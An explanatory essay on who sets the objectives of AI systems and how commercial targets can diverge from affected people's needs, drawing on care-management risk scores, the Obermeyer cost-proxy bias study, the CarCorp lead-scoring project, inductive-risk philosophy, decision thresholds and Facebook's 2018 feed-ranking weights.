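# Commercial interests and the needs of affected communities in setting the objectives of AI systems

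## What an AI system's objective is and who sets it

Most AI systems in everyday use are built around a number. A social media feed first shows the posts a person is most likely to react to, a hospital's software ranks patients by risk, and engineers adjust a chatbot until its answers score well with human or automated graders. The organisation that builds or buys the system usually picks the number, and it has revenue to earn or a budget to keep to. The system's affected community is the people whose lives it changes, whether or not they use it or pay for it. They usually have no part in choosing the number, which may or may not capture what they need.

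An AI system's objective is what its makers build it to achieve, as shown by the training target, the reward signals and the measures they use to approve changes. If a film service trains its recommender to increase hours watched and approves changes by the same measure, then hours watched is the objective, even if the company tells customers that the recommender is meant to help them discover great films.

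Four layers lie between an organisation's purpose and a trained system: the goal, a measure that stands for the goal, the target variable or reward signal that engineers train on, and the test that a new version must pass before release. Different people often make the decisions at each layer, which is one reason it can be hard to say who set the objective.

### A programme that picks patients for extra care

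In care management, a nurse or other care manager phones chronically ill patients, sorts out their medicines, books appointments and tries to keep them out of hospital. There are never enough places, so somebody has to choose which patients get one. *Managing high-risk patients* describes one such programme at Massachusetts General Hospital, which aims to improve care and save money for Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. The programme picks patients by their past costs and a risk score.

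There is a fuller record of a programme in North Carolina, in *Active Redesign of a Medicaid Care Management Strategy* (DuBard and Jackson, 2018). DuBard and Jackson both worked for Community Care of North Carolina, a network that supports more than 1,600 primary care practices. The network faces the same selection problem as a single hospital.

The network's goal came from the state legislature, which in 2009 required it to extend its care coordination to aged, blind and disabled people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The state Medicaid agency paid the network a fixed fee per member, and the network had to improve care and hold down costs within that budget. It had more than 1.6 million members and could give intensive support to fewer than one in a hundred at a time. In a private firm, owners and executives would normally set the goal.

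The programme's managers and analysts had to turn "help patients with complex needs" into a quantity, and over the years they used several. At first doctors and hospitals referred most of the patients, while a points system flagged others for factors such as diabetes, eight or more medicines or very high past costs. In 2011 the analysts introduced a measure of preventable hospital spending above the norm for similarly ill people, followed by predicted risk of hospitalisation in 2013 and expected savings in 2015. *Prediction Models for Future High-Need High-Cost Healthcare Use*, a systematic review, found that some programmes elsewhere define their patients by past use of care, some by spending and some by clinical profile. All of these are proxies, measurable quantities that people use in place of the thing that matters, as when a school uses exam marks in place of learning.

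The target variable is the quantity that engineers train a model to predict, typically something like next year's medical cost. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* points out that commercial tools for choosing patients often predict spending. The tool that Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* used cost as a proxy for illness.

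The North Carolina analysts wanted to predict savings instead. This is harder, because nobody can observe what a patient would have cost without help. They built the number in steps:

1. They took 14,839 patients from 2010 who had made a preventable hospital visit but had no care manager, and fitted a linear regression that predicted each person's later spending from age, diagnoses, medicines, past visits and so on.
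2. They applied that formula to 23,455 patients who did get a care manager in 2011–12. For each patient this gave an expected spend, *E*, in the absence of help.
3. They subtracted what the patient actually cost over the six months after help began, *A*. The difference, *V* = *E* − *A*, was the target variable.
4. They fitted a second regression to predict *V* from facts on file before the help began.

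The second formula gives each new patient an "Impactability Score", measured in expected dollars saved per month. Patients who scored above 200, or more than $1,200 over six months, went to the front of the queue.

The choice of target changes which patients are offered care management. Of 337 members on dialysis with diabetes, 299 scored below the threshold, while 157 people whom the disease classification counted as healthy scored above it. DuBard and Jackson have a reasonable case for this: a scarce place does little good if it goes to someone whose care it will not change, and some patients with lower costs benefit a lot. But the score counts only benefits that appear in six months of bills, and they acknowledge that care management may also be worthwhile for longer-term outcomes or a better patient experience. Care managers consider patients' own goals later, when they make a plan with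 each patient, but the published method does not describe patients choosing or commenting on what the score should predict.

Data scientists normally set the objective, using whatever data they have. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen of them, eight in education and seven in healthcare. The interviewees balanced five criteria: validity (whether the definition measures what they mean), predictive performance, simplicity, the resources required, and how easily the definition transfers to other sites. They tended to compromise validity first. One had a hard cutoff for predictive performance, 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but nobody had a comparable cutoff for validity, which is much harder to reduce to one number. Another, in a project meant to demonstrate a method, began by predicting heart complications of diabetes,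 found them hard to predict, and switched to kidney function.

Managers also influence objectives, but the interviews do not show them simply handing objectives down. One analyst abandoned a richer model of student "engagement" because product managers and software engineers distrusted it whenever it contradicted their hopes for a new feature. The interviewees were fifteen people from the researchers' own professional networks, so the interviews cannot establish how common any of this is.

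Often a vendor's staff, rather than the hospital's own, choose the target. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024, and that 80% of those hospitals got at least some of it from the company that supplies their records system. In such cases the vendor's staff will usually have chosen the target variable before the hospital sees the product.

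### The test before release

DuBard and Jackson published their main comparison after the score was already in use, but it shows that they judged the score by savings. They used each of several methods to select 5,000 past patients, then estimated how much care management had saved per patient over six months. The estimate was $5,922 for patients selected by the Impactability Score, $2,748 for the most frequent emergency visitors, $2,178 for the most frequent inpatients, $1,650 for those who scored highest on a standard federal risk measure, and $1,470 for a random sample.

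That margin should be discounted somewhat, because the analysts trained the score to predict savings and then judged it on savings, using the same patients whose records they had built it from. The methods might have ranked differently if compared on patients' health or satisfaction.

Hospitals that use predictive models most often have them evaluated by a dedicated committee or task force (66%) or by department heads (60%), according to Chang and colleagues. The survey did not list patients as a possible answer, though some committees may include them. Most hospitals check at least some of their models for accuracy and bias, but they were less likely to check those used for outpatient follow-up and billing than those used for clinical care, the Association of Health Care Journalists reported in *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025). Models used to choose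 people for care management are among those checked less often.

An accuracy check can also miss that a model has the wrong target. It compares predictions with the outcome the evaluators have on file, so a model that predicts cost very well will score highly even if the hospital wanted to find illness. More data will not help, because the model will only get better at reproducing the flawed target, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a statistical test for this problem, which checks whether the algorithm is better at predicting the outcomes it may legitimately track than those it should not.

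### Chatbots, feeds and live experiments

Chatbot makers train their models with reward signals, which are scores given to a model's outputs during training. The training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A user's thumbs-up can serve as a reward signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company combines several signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for the model, and whether users like it. OpenAI's staff choose the signals and their weights, and these choices shape how the finished model behaves. The staff also run the checks on a new version, ending with a small A/B test, and decide whether to launch it.

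In an A/B test, a company gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares what they do. A shop might show half its website's visitors a green button and half a blue one, then count the sales from each group. Tests of feeds often compare engagement, meaning measured use of a product, such as the minutes someone spends watching videos. Several platforms have kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, and *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that those users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less likely to keep using them. Both results matter to a company that sells advertising.

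Companies rarely look at one metric alone. A guardrail metric is a measure that a change may not worsen beyond a set limit. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) gives an example from Spotify, where a team wants people to play more minutes of music and uses podcast minutes as the guardrail. The paper's decision rule recommends release only if there is statistical evidence that δ > 0 on at least one success metric and that δ > −*m* on every guardrail, where δ is the change that the new version makes to a metric and *m* is the loss the company will tolerate. There must also be no sign of a significant decline elsewhere, and the experiment must be sound. The company can make some metrics compulsory and let the team choose what should improve.

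The guardrail in this example protects another part of Spotify's own business. A guardrail can also protect the public, but only if somebody puts a measure of the public's interest on the list and picks a small enough *m*.

Software now does some of this work. *AgentX* (2026), a technical report on a system at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, describes AI agents that propose changes to the recommender, write the code, run the A/B tests and judge the results, which then serve as the reward for the next round. In three weeks the agents turned 374 ideas into ten launchable changes, with a gain of 0.561% in time spent in the app and more than 100 million yuan in annualised revenue. The system combines several business aims into a composite score, and each line of business has its own guardrails. Severe damage blocks a change, while moderate damage sends it to an exception review, which it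 can pass if the gain is large enough. The agents search much faster than engineers could, but the company still chooses what they search for and how much harm to accept for a given gain.

### Owner, customer, user, bystander

It helps to separate four roles: the owner, who controls the AI system; the paying customer, who funds it; the user, who works with it directly; and the people it affects who neither use it nor pay for it. People discussing AI often speak of "the operator" as if there were only one party on the commercial side.

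In care management, the AI system's owner may be a software vendor, and the customer is often a health plan or an employer. *A Roadmap for Optimizing Asthma Care Management via Computational Approaches* notes that almost all private plans provide care management and most major employers buy it. The user is the care manager who reads the list of selected patients. A patient who narrowly misses selection may never learn that the list existed.

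| System | Owner | Who pays | Who uses it | Who bears the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free social feed | Platform company | Advertisers | People who scroll and post | Users, and outsiders whom a viral falsehood harms |
| Subscription chatbot | AI company | Subscribers or their employers | Subscribers and staff | Whoever acts on a bad answer, and the people around them |
| Insurer's risk score | Insurer or software vendor | Insurer, out of premiums | Care managers, actuaries | Patients whom the score ranks too low |
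| Ride-hailing app | Platform company | Riders | Riders and drivers | Drivers through their pay, riders through fares and waits, residents through traffic |

Even within one organisation, such algorithms can have different objectives, such as identifying who is ill or who is about to leave. An insurer whose comments appear in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* said that it had them in almost every part of its business, from care management to marketing and member retention.

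People who are neither users nor customers have the weakest position, because the company may not collect data on them. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Waze, Google's navigation app, which sent drivers down residential streets unsuited to heavy traffic. Residents who did not use the app had no explicit channel for giving feedback. Ride-hailing drivers do use the app, but they don't control it either. The paper describes Uber's matching of riders to drivers as maximising profit while holding down drivers' wages, and observes that a fairness fix would only spread the low wages evenly.

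### Whose wants become the number

When the owner, the customer, the user and the other people affected want different things, whose wants determine the number that the system maximises?

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, and social alignment if its goals fit those of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. They imagine a developer who builds a recommender to maximise engagement, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and carries on. The system does what its operator wants, so better engineering alone would not solve the problem.

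Commercial interests and the needs of affected people often do not conflict. Patients and those who pay for their care both want to avoid hospital stays. Subscribers who get correct answers have a reason to renew, and listeners who enjoy the music play more of it. In such cases, a system that pursues a commercial target can serve people well even if nobody consulted them, and the revenue keeps the service running.

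Commercial interests conflict with the needs of affected people when meeting those needs costs money. Waze could keep traffic off a steep residential street, but its users would get slower routes. A care manager might make life easier for a dialysis patient without reducing the patient's bills, and that work would have no value on a measure of six-month savings.

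## Why choosing a target is a value judgement

Passi and Barocas (2019) follow one company's attempt to turn a business goal into a target variable in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. One of them spent six months of 2017 as a data scientist at a multi-billion-dollar US e-commerce and media company, conducted more than fifty interviews and took over 400 pages of notes. The project belonged to a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collects the details of people who need a car loan but have poor or short credit records, and sells these details, known as leads, to car dealers.

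CarCorp's project manager wanted to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them, but staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, which meant somebody the dealer could finance. Dealers have different approval rules, so the task became predicting which dealer was most likely to approve each person's loan.

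That version failed for lack of data. CarCorp processed close to two million leads in 2017, but few dealers told it whom they had approved, because they had little reason to. The team knew that dealers rely heavily on credit scores. The law stopped CarCorp from getting anyone's exact score without consent, but it had score ranges for about a tenth of its leads and hoped to predict the rest. The ranges came from different suppliers and overlapped. For example, one supplier might use 476–525 and another 451–500. The business analysts then told the team that, according to market wisdom, a score above 500 greatly improves a person's chance of approval. The team now needed only two classes, and it defined a good lead as a person with a credit score over 500.

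Even this proved too hard. Many records fell in the 476–525 range, which spans both sides of the line, and the best models did little better than chance. The team tried free tax data by postcode, but it did not help. They considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but could not tell whether it would help without buying it first. Two months later the company halted the project.

The official goal was "lead quality" throughout, but the two versions would have treated borrowers quite differently. With matching, nearly everyone has some chance of reaching a dealer, though the model copies any prejudices in the dealers' past decisions. With the line at 500, people below it may never reach a dealer, including some whom dealers used to finance, but dealers might consider people above it whom they would once have turned away. Passi and Barocas think it is far from obvious which version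 is fairer. The answer depends on whether one cares more about each borrower's chance of a loan or about changing dealers' habits. The team never openly debated this. Its choice depended on the data it had, the price of more data and the difficulty of the prediction.

The study followed one project, and no model reached a customer, so it cannot show harm to borrowers. But Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in the company's other projects. The data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed also described something similar, and they tended to compromise validity first.

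### Inductive risk

Were CarCorp's data scientists making value judgements, or only solving a technical problem that somebody else had set? Philosophers of science have argued about a version of this question for decades. Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that philosophers of the 1930s and 1940s separated the context of discovery, where a scientist arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, where only reason and evidence were supposed to count. In the 1950s and 1960s, several philosophers pointed out that values enter into justification too.

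Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave a famous version of the argument. He set aside the easier points that scientists are human and that somebody has to choose which problems to study, because an opponent can grant both and reply that those choices come before the science starts. His own argument runs like this:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
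2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis. Whoever accepts one may be accepting a falsehood, and whoever rejects one may be rejecting a truth.
3. So the scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough.
4. How much is enough depends on how bad each mistake would be, which is an ethical question.

It follows that scientists make value judgements in the course of doing science. In Rudner's factory examples, we want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient before we accept that claim, but we accept less certainty about a batch of belt buckles. Statisticians face the same decision when they pick a significance level. A researcher who tests at the 5% level accepts a one-in-twenty chance of reporting an effect when there is none, and no theory dictates that figure. Philosophers now call the chance of such mistakes inductive risk.

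Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, attacked Rudner's first premise, that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. Jeffrey argued that we cannot say whether this is enough to accept the whole batch as safe until we know what the batch is for, since the same evidence might justify inoculating monkeys but not children. Scientific laws are harder still, because people rely on them in many decisions with different stakes, and no single standard of evidence could suit them all. He concluded that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses but report how probable each one is, so that people with a decision to make can combine that probability with their own stakes. He did not present this as a fully satisfactory position, only as the consequence of Rudner's reasoning once the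 first premise is dropped.

Rudner anticipated this objection. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, and so has still made a value judgement. That inference seems hasty, because I can be 80% confident of rain without first deciding whether I have enough evidence to accept that figure.

A person can simply hold that degree of belief. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with the critics of Rudner's original argument. She argues that his conclusion still holds for scientists who advise policy makers, partly because private and public decisions differ.

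The dispute matters less for AI systems, because Jeffrey's answer works only for someone who can stop at assigning a probability. Software that enrols patients in a care programme also compares each patient's score with a cut-off, and only some patients then get a call from a nurse. Jeffrey's worry that nobody knows what a hypothesis will be used for does not apply here either, since the hospital bought the software for this one purpose. He allowed that the context usually makes the purpose clear in factory inspection, and a deployed AI system is much closer to factory inspection than to a law of physics.

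A data scientist could still give the hospital probabilities and let it set the cut-off. This is sensible and makes the value judgement easier to see, but somebody at the hospital still has to make it. The data scientist has also already decided which outcome to predict. Rudner left the choice of problem out of his argument because an opponent could call it pre-scientific. Leaving it out may protect the reputation of science, but it does not help the people the choice affects, such as a borrower with a score of 490.

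### How the costs of mistakes set the cut-off

Suppose a programme must decide whether to phone a patient, and a model gives the probability *p* that the patient will become seriously ill without help. The programme can make two mistakes. A false alarm, or false positive (FP), is calling somebody who would have been fine. A miss, or false negative (FN), is not calling somebody who needed a call. Let *c*_FP and *c*_FN measure how much worse each mistake is than the right decision, so that right decisions count as zero.

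If the programme calls, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *c*_FP. If it does not call, the expected cost is *p* × *c*_FN. Calling is the better choice when

(1 − *p*) × *c*_FP < *p* × *c*_FN,

which rearranges to

*p* > *c*_FP / (*c*_FP + *c*_FN).

This is a special case of a rule that Jeffrey put in a footnote. To compare two acts under this rule, we work out how much better the first would be than the second if each hypothesis were true, multiply each difference by the probability of that hypothesis, and add up the results. We choose the first act if the total is positive.

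Now consider a patient whose *p* is 0.3, with invented figures for the loss from each kind of error. For the payer, an unnecessary course of care costs 1 unit, as do the extra bills after a miss. The threshold is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so the patient gets no call. For the patient, an unnecessary call is a nuisance, a loss of 1 unit, while a miss might mean weeks in hospital and lasting damage, a loss of 9. The threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, so the patient should get the call. Comparing expected losses gives the same results, with 0.7 for calling and 0.3 for not calling for the payer, and 0.7 and 2.7 for the patient. The model and its prediction are the same in both cases, and a more accurate model would not settle which set of losses to use.

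The formula also gives the weighting that a cut-off implies. Anyone who acts only above a cut-off *t* is behaving as if a miss were (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm. At a cut-off of 0.5 the two count as equally bad, at 0.1 a miss counts as nine times as bad, and at 0.01 it counts as ninety-nine times as bad. A developer who keeps the software's default cut-off of 0.5 has weighed the two mistakes equally, perhaps without noticing.

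Care programmes have few places, so in practice the budget often fixes the cut-off. A false alarm can then deprive another patient of a place, and a threshold that suited one patient could be bad for patients as a group. The payer's costs are legitimate too, since money wasted on unnecessary care cannot be spent on something else. But the formula needs numbers for both mistakes, and an organisation will tend to count the costs that appear in its own accounts. For example, if CarCorp sends a dealer too many people the dealer cannot finance, the dealer may cancel, but CarCorp may never find out that it dropped a borrower the dealer would have financed, who then lost a chance of a loan.

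### Whether the target measures the right thing

The threshold formula assumes that *p* is the probability of the thing that matters, but usually nobody can observe that thing directly. Social scientists call a quality such as health, depression or creditworthiness a construct, and a measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures the construct. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* cites Jacobs and Wallach (2021), among others, for applying this idea to computer systems: developers assess constructs through observable proxies, and a mismatch between the two causes many of the harms that people describe as unfairness. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) draws on Jacobs and Wallach to claim that measurement bias is inevitable, and that it is a particular problem when it tilts the target against a vulnerable group. If every measure has some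 error, developers who choose a target are also choosing which people it will misjudge.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted an algorithm to detect benefit fraud. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the department used inaccurate claims as a proxy, which included claims from people who had made accidental mistakes on the form. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* reports that independent investigations later found that the algorithm's errors were unevenly distributed by age, disability and other attributes. Arrests are a similarly imperfect proxy for crime because they depend partly on where the police look.

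Developers can check a target before they train on it. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) recommends checking for predictive validity, which means that the target predicts other outcomes it ought to be related to. If missed payments are a good measure of creditworthiness, for instance, they should also predict bankruptcy. Developers can also check for discriminant validity, which means that a measure does not capture something it shouldn't. A questionnaire for depression lacks discriminant validity if it actually measures anxiety.

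The statistical test in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* applies the second idea to a finished model. An evaluator lists one or more permissible outcomes, such as grades or employment after graduation for a university admissions model, and an impermissible one, such as race. The evaluator then measures the model's average error in predicting each. The model passes only if there is good statistical evidence that its error is larger for the impermissible outcome than for every permissible one. In the paper's admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race. A model that does not pass may still be valid, but the result is a reason to reconsider the target. A person has to judge which outcomes are permissible and which are impermissible before the test can be run.

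### When cost stood for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* shows the harm a poor proxy can do on a large scale. It examines a commercial tool for choosing care-management patients. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer and colleagues had the tool's inputs, scores and target, along with the patients' medical records, whereas outsiders normally have to guess how such a tool works.

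The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. All had insurance, mostly commercial, and their average age was about 51. Each year the algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, medicines and detailed costs but not race, to predict their total medical spending for the coming year. The hospital automatically identified for enrolment in its programme patients above the 97th percentile of predicted spending, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

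If the score measured health needs equally well for everyone, Black and white patients with the same score would be equally ill on average. But at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Based on earlier studies, the gap in blood sugar control alone would imply a 30% difference in mortality.

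Yet the algorithm did well at the task its maker had set, which was to predict costs. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059, so an evaluator who compared predicted with actual costs would have found little wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues did not establish why their costs were lower, but they point to earlier research on barriers such as transport, work and child care, on discrimination by doctors, and on Black patients' lower trust in the health system.

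There were sensible reasons to choose cost. The programme existed partly to save money, insurers record costs carefully, and sicker people generally cost more. An article in HIT Consultant, a trade publication, recommends projected cost as a practical proxy for severity on the same grounds. The Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies built similar tools. But the correlation between cost and illness is weaker for people who have trouble getting care.

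To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers ran a simulation. They repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient above the 97th percentile with a sicker Black patient from below it, until the patients on either side of that threshold were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase is more a measure of the distortion than a forecast of what better software would do, because the simulation used patients' actual conditions that year, which a working model would have to predict.

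The researchers also trained three new models in the same way, each on a different target. They used two thirds of the patients for training and the remaining third for testing. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
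| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the selected group, but that group accounts for less of the hospital's spending. Care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, and it tends to increase spending on things like primary care. A payer who wanted savings therefore had a good reason to predict avoidable costs. The model that predicted avoidable costs found more of them than the total-cost model did, and it also selected more Black patients. Total cost, the conventional target, served patients badly and was probably not the best target for the payer either.

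Doctors' decisions did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores, and the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' own test. Enrolling the same number of people by predicted chronic conditions would have raised the Black share to 29.2%.

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together they then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. They kept the same kind of data and training process and changed only what the model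 predicted. When the paper came out in 2019, the change was still planned for a future version of the product.

### What has changed since 2019

Standard practice has changed less than research has. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) reports that programmes for people on Medicaid still typically use scores that predict future cost or use of hospitals and emergency departments to choose patients.

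They propose ranking patients by how much the programme would help them, an approach close to North Carolina's Impactability Score. Their reasoning counts against using the number of illnesses as a target, as well as cost, since a care manager can do little for a comatose patient on a ventilator, however ill. Obermeyer and colleagues had noted that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

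Sheth and colleagues compared the two approaches among 9,266 adults on Medicaid in Washington State in 2024. Some clinics kept ranking patients by their risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay, while others switched to ranking them by the predicted reduction in such visits. The care teams did not know which method had produced their lists. The clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer visits per 1,000 member-months (one member-month is one person enrolled for one month) than those that kept the old method, and the effects were consistent across racial and ethnic groups.

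The result is promising, but the health system and Waymark, the company that ran the programme, chose which clinics would switch, so the two groups may have differed in ways the analysis could not adjust for. Waymark staff are among the researchers, and the company has a financial interest in the new target because health plans pay it out of the savings from fewer emergency visits and hospital stays. Both methods also chose only from the 30% of patients at highest predicted risk, so anyone the risk model missed could not rank high on the new list.

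The 2025 study *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* returns to the choice between total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as targets. It presents a method, AEquity, that can identify the least biased of the three from a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. A hospital could therefore compare targets before building a full model. But the method can only compare outcomes that someone has recorded and chosen to include.

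*AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) describes how an audit should have worked in the Obermeyer case. Before deployment, the developer and the hospital, under independent audit, would have asked what predicted cost measures and for whom. Comparing claims with clinical records would have exposed the problem. The hospital would then have kept checking who actually enrolled, because equal selection does not guarantee equal uptake. Enrolment also depends on whether the programme can reach people, whether they trust it and whether it is offered in their language. This recommendation is not evidence that health systems now carry out such checks.

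### Is it neutral to measure what people choose?

A company might reply that it can avoid value judgements by measuring what people choose. It can count what customers buy instead of deciding which films are good or which cars are worth the money. This argument has considerable merit, because customers usually know more about their own lives than a data science team does, and a company that overrode their choices would have to justify its right to do so.

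But somebody has to decide whose choices to count. Berendt (2018), in *AI for the Common Good*, observes that a market price can indicate value in commercial applications, but not in "social good" projects, where the people who benefit generally do not pay. Prices have the same limitation in commerce whenever the customer is not the person affected. CarCorp's first target measured the dealers' choices. CarCorp never considered a target based on what borrowers would have chosen, perhaps a cheaper loan or a more honest dealer.

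People's choices also depend on the options they have. Medical spending partly reflects choices by patients and doctors, and someone who skips a specialist appointment because there is no bus has in a sense chosen not to go. A model trained on spending cannot distinguish that person from someone who skipped it because they felt well. Whether clicks show what people want is also disputed. Even a company that asked everyone what they wanted would have to decide how to combine their answers.

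Financial aid at US universities shows how a target that measures people's choices can favour those with money. Passi and Barocas describe "financial-aid leveraging", in which a university predicts how much each applicant is willing to pay and how large a discount would win them over from a competitor. The model's target is the applicant's decision about where to enrol. Suppose the university has $20,000 a year to give away, enough to cover full tuition for one poor student. It could instead offer $5,000 each to four wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Each of them pays the remaining $15,000, which over four years brings in an extra $240,000. Even if the model predicts all four decisions correctly, the poor student, who cannot enrol without the full $20,000, gets nothing. A university could instead look for the most diverse group of students that would reach a given graduation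 rate, which would lead it to make different offers.

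## How revenue goals shape social media feeds

Each time somebody opens a social media app, software decides which posts to show first, relying heavily on measurements of what people choose. The company knows much more about what people click, watch and share than about what they would say they want, and it has a financial reason to show them whatever keeps them on the app. The company that owns Facebook and Instagram, now named Meta, earned nearly all of its $86 billion revenue in 2020 by selling users' attention to advertisers, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation that draws on internal documents. Meta has warned investors for years that its revenue may suffer if users engage less, as Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin point out in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*.

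### From predictions to a ranking

A typical feed ranks posts in four steps:

1. The software collects posts that it could show, from accounts the person follows and often from other accounts too.
2. For each post, a model predicts the probability that this person will like it, share it, comment on it and so on. In April 2023 Twitter's model predicted ten such actions, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes.
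3. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results.
4. It puts the posts with the highest totals at the top.

With three actions, the formula is

score = *w*_like × P(like) + *w*_reshare × P(reshare) + *w*_comment × P(comment).

Suppose the software is choosing between a friend's graduation photo and a stranger's rant about a local school. A like counts for 1 point and a reshare for 5. The probabilities below are invented.

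| Post | P(like) | P(reshare) | P(comment) | Score if a comment counts 2 | Score if a comment counts 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduation photo | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Rant | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 1.10 |

The photo ranks above the rant when a comment has a weight of 2 and below it when the weight is 15. The order switches at 3.75. The predictions about this user are the same at every weight, so the company determines which post ranks first by choosing the weight.

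*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which came out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms, reports that the full formula in real systems often has hundreds of extra terms. It also reports that there is no agreed method for finding the weights that best keep users coming back. Testing each set of weights requires a large, long experiment, so companies can only try a few.

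The weights are only one thing a platform might be "maximising". The workshop paper also lists company-wide goals, team goals for the next six to twelve months, and the results of the one- or two-week experiments used to decide whether a change goes live. An executive who denies that the company maximises time spent could be right about one of these and wrong about another.

### Facebook's 2018 weights

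In late 2017 people were commenting on, liking and resharing Facebook posts less than they used to. That December, Metz reported for CNN, the company settled on a new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), and it launched the change early in 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice, saying he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. He cited research that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than talking to friends. According to internal memos, the company also made the change because it feared people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. The two reasons are compatible, since, as one employee said in a training video, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

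Hagey and Horwitz list the points that Facebook gave to interactions to measure success. A like was worth 1 point. A reaction emoji, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation was worth 5. An RSVP to an event or a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the two people interacting were friends, members of the same group or strangers. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* puts comments at 15 to 30 points in January 2018, with longer comments worth more.

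The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. Time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But tests from August 2018 showed that the decline in comments had slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. Users also found posts from close friends and family more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

But staff found that the effects of rewarding comments and reshares outweighed these benefits. In repeated surveys that summer, many users told data scientists that their feeds had got worse. Researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new formula had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt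 pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

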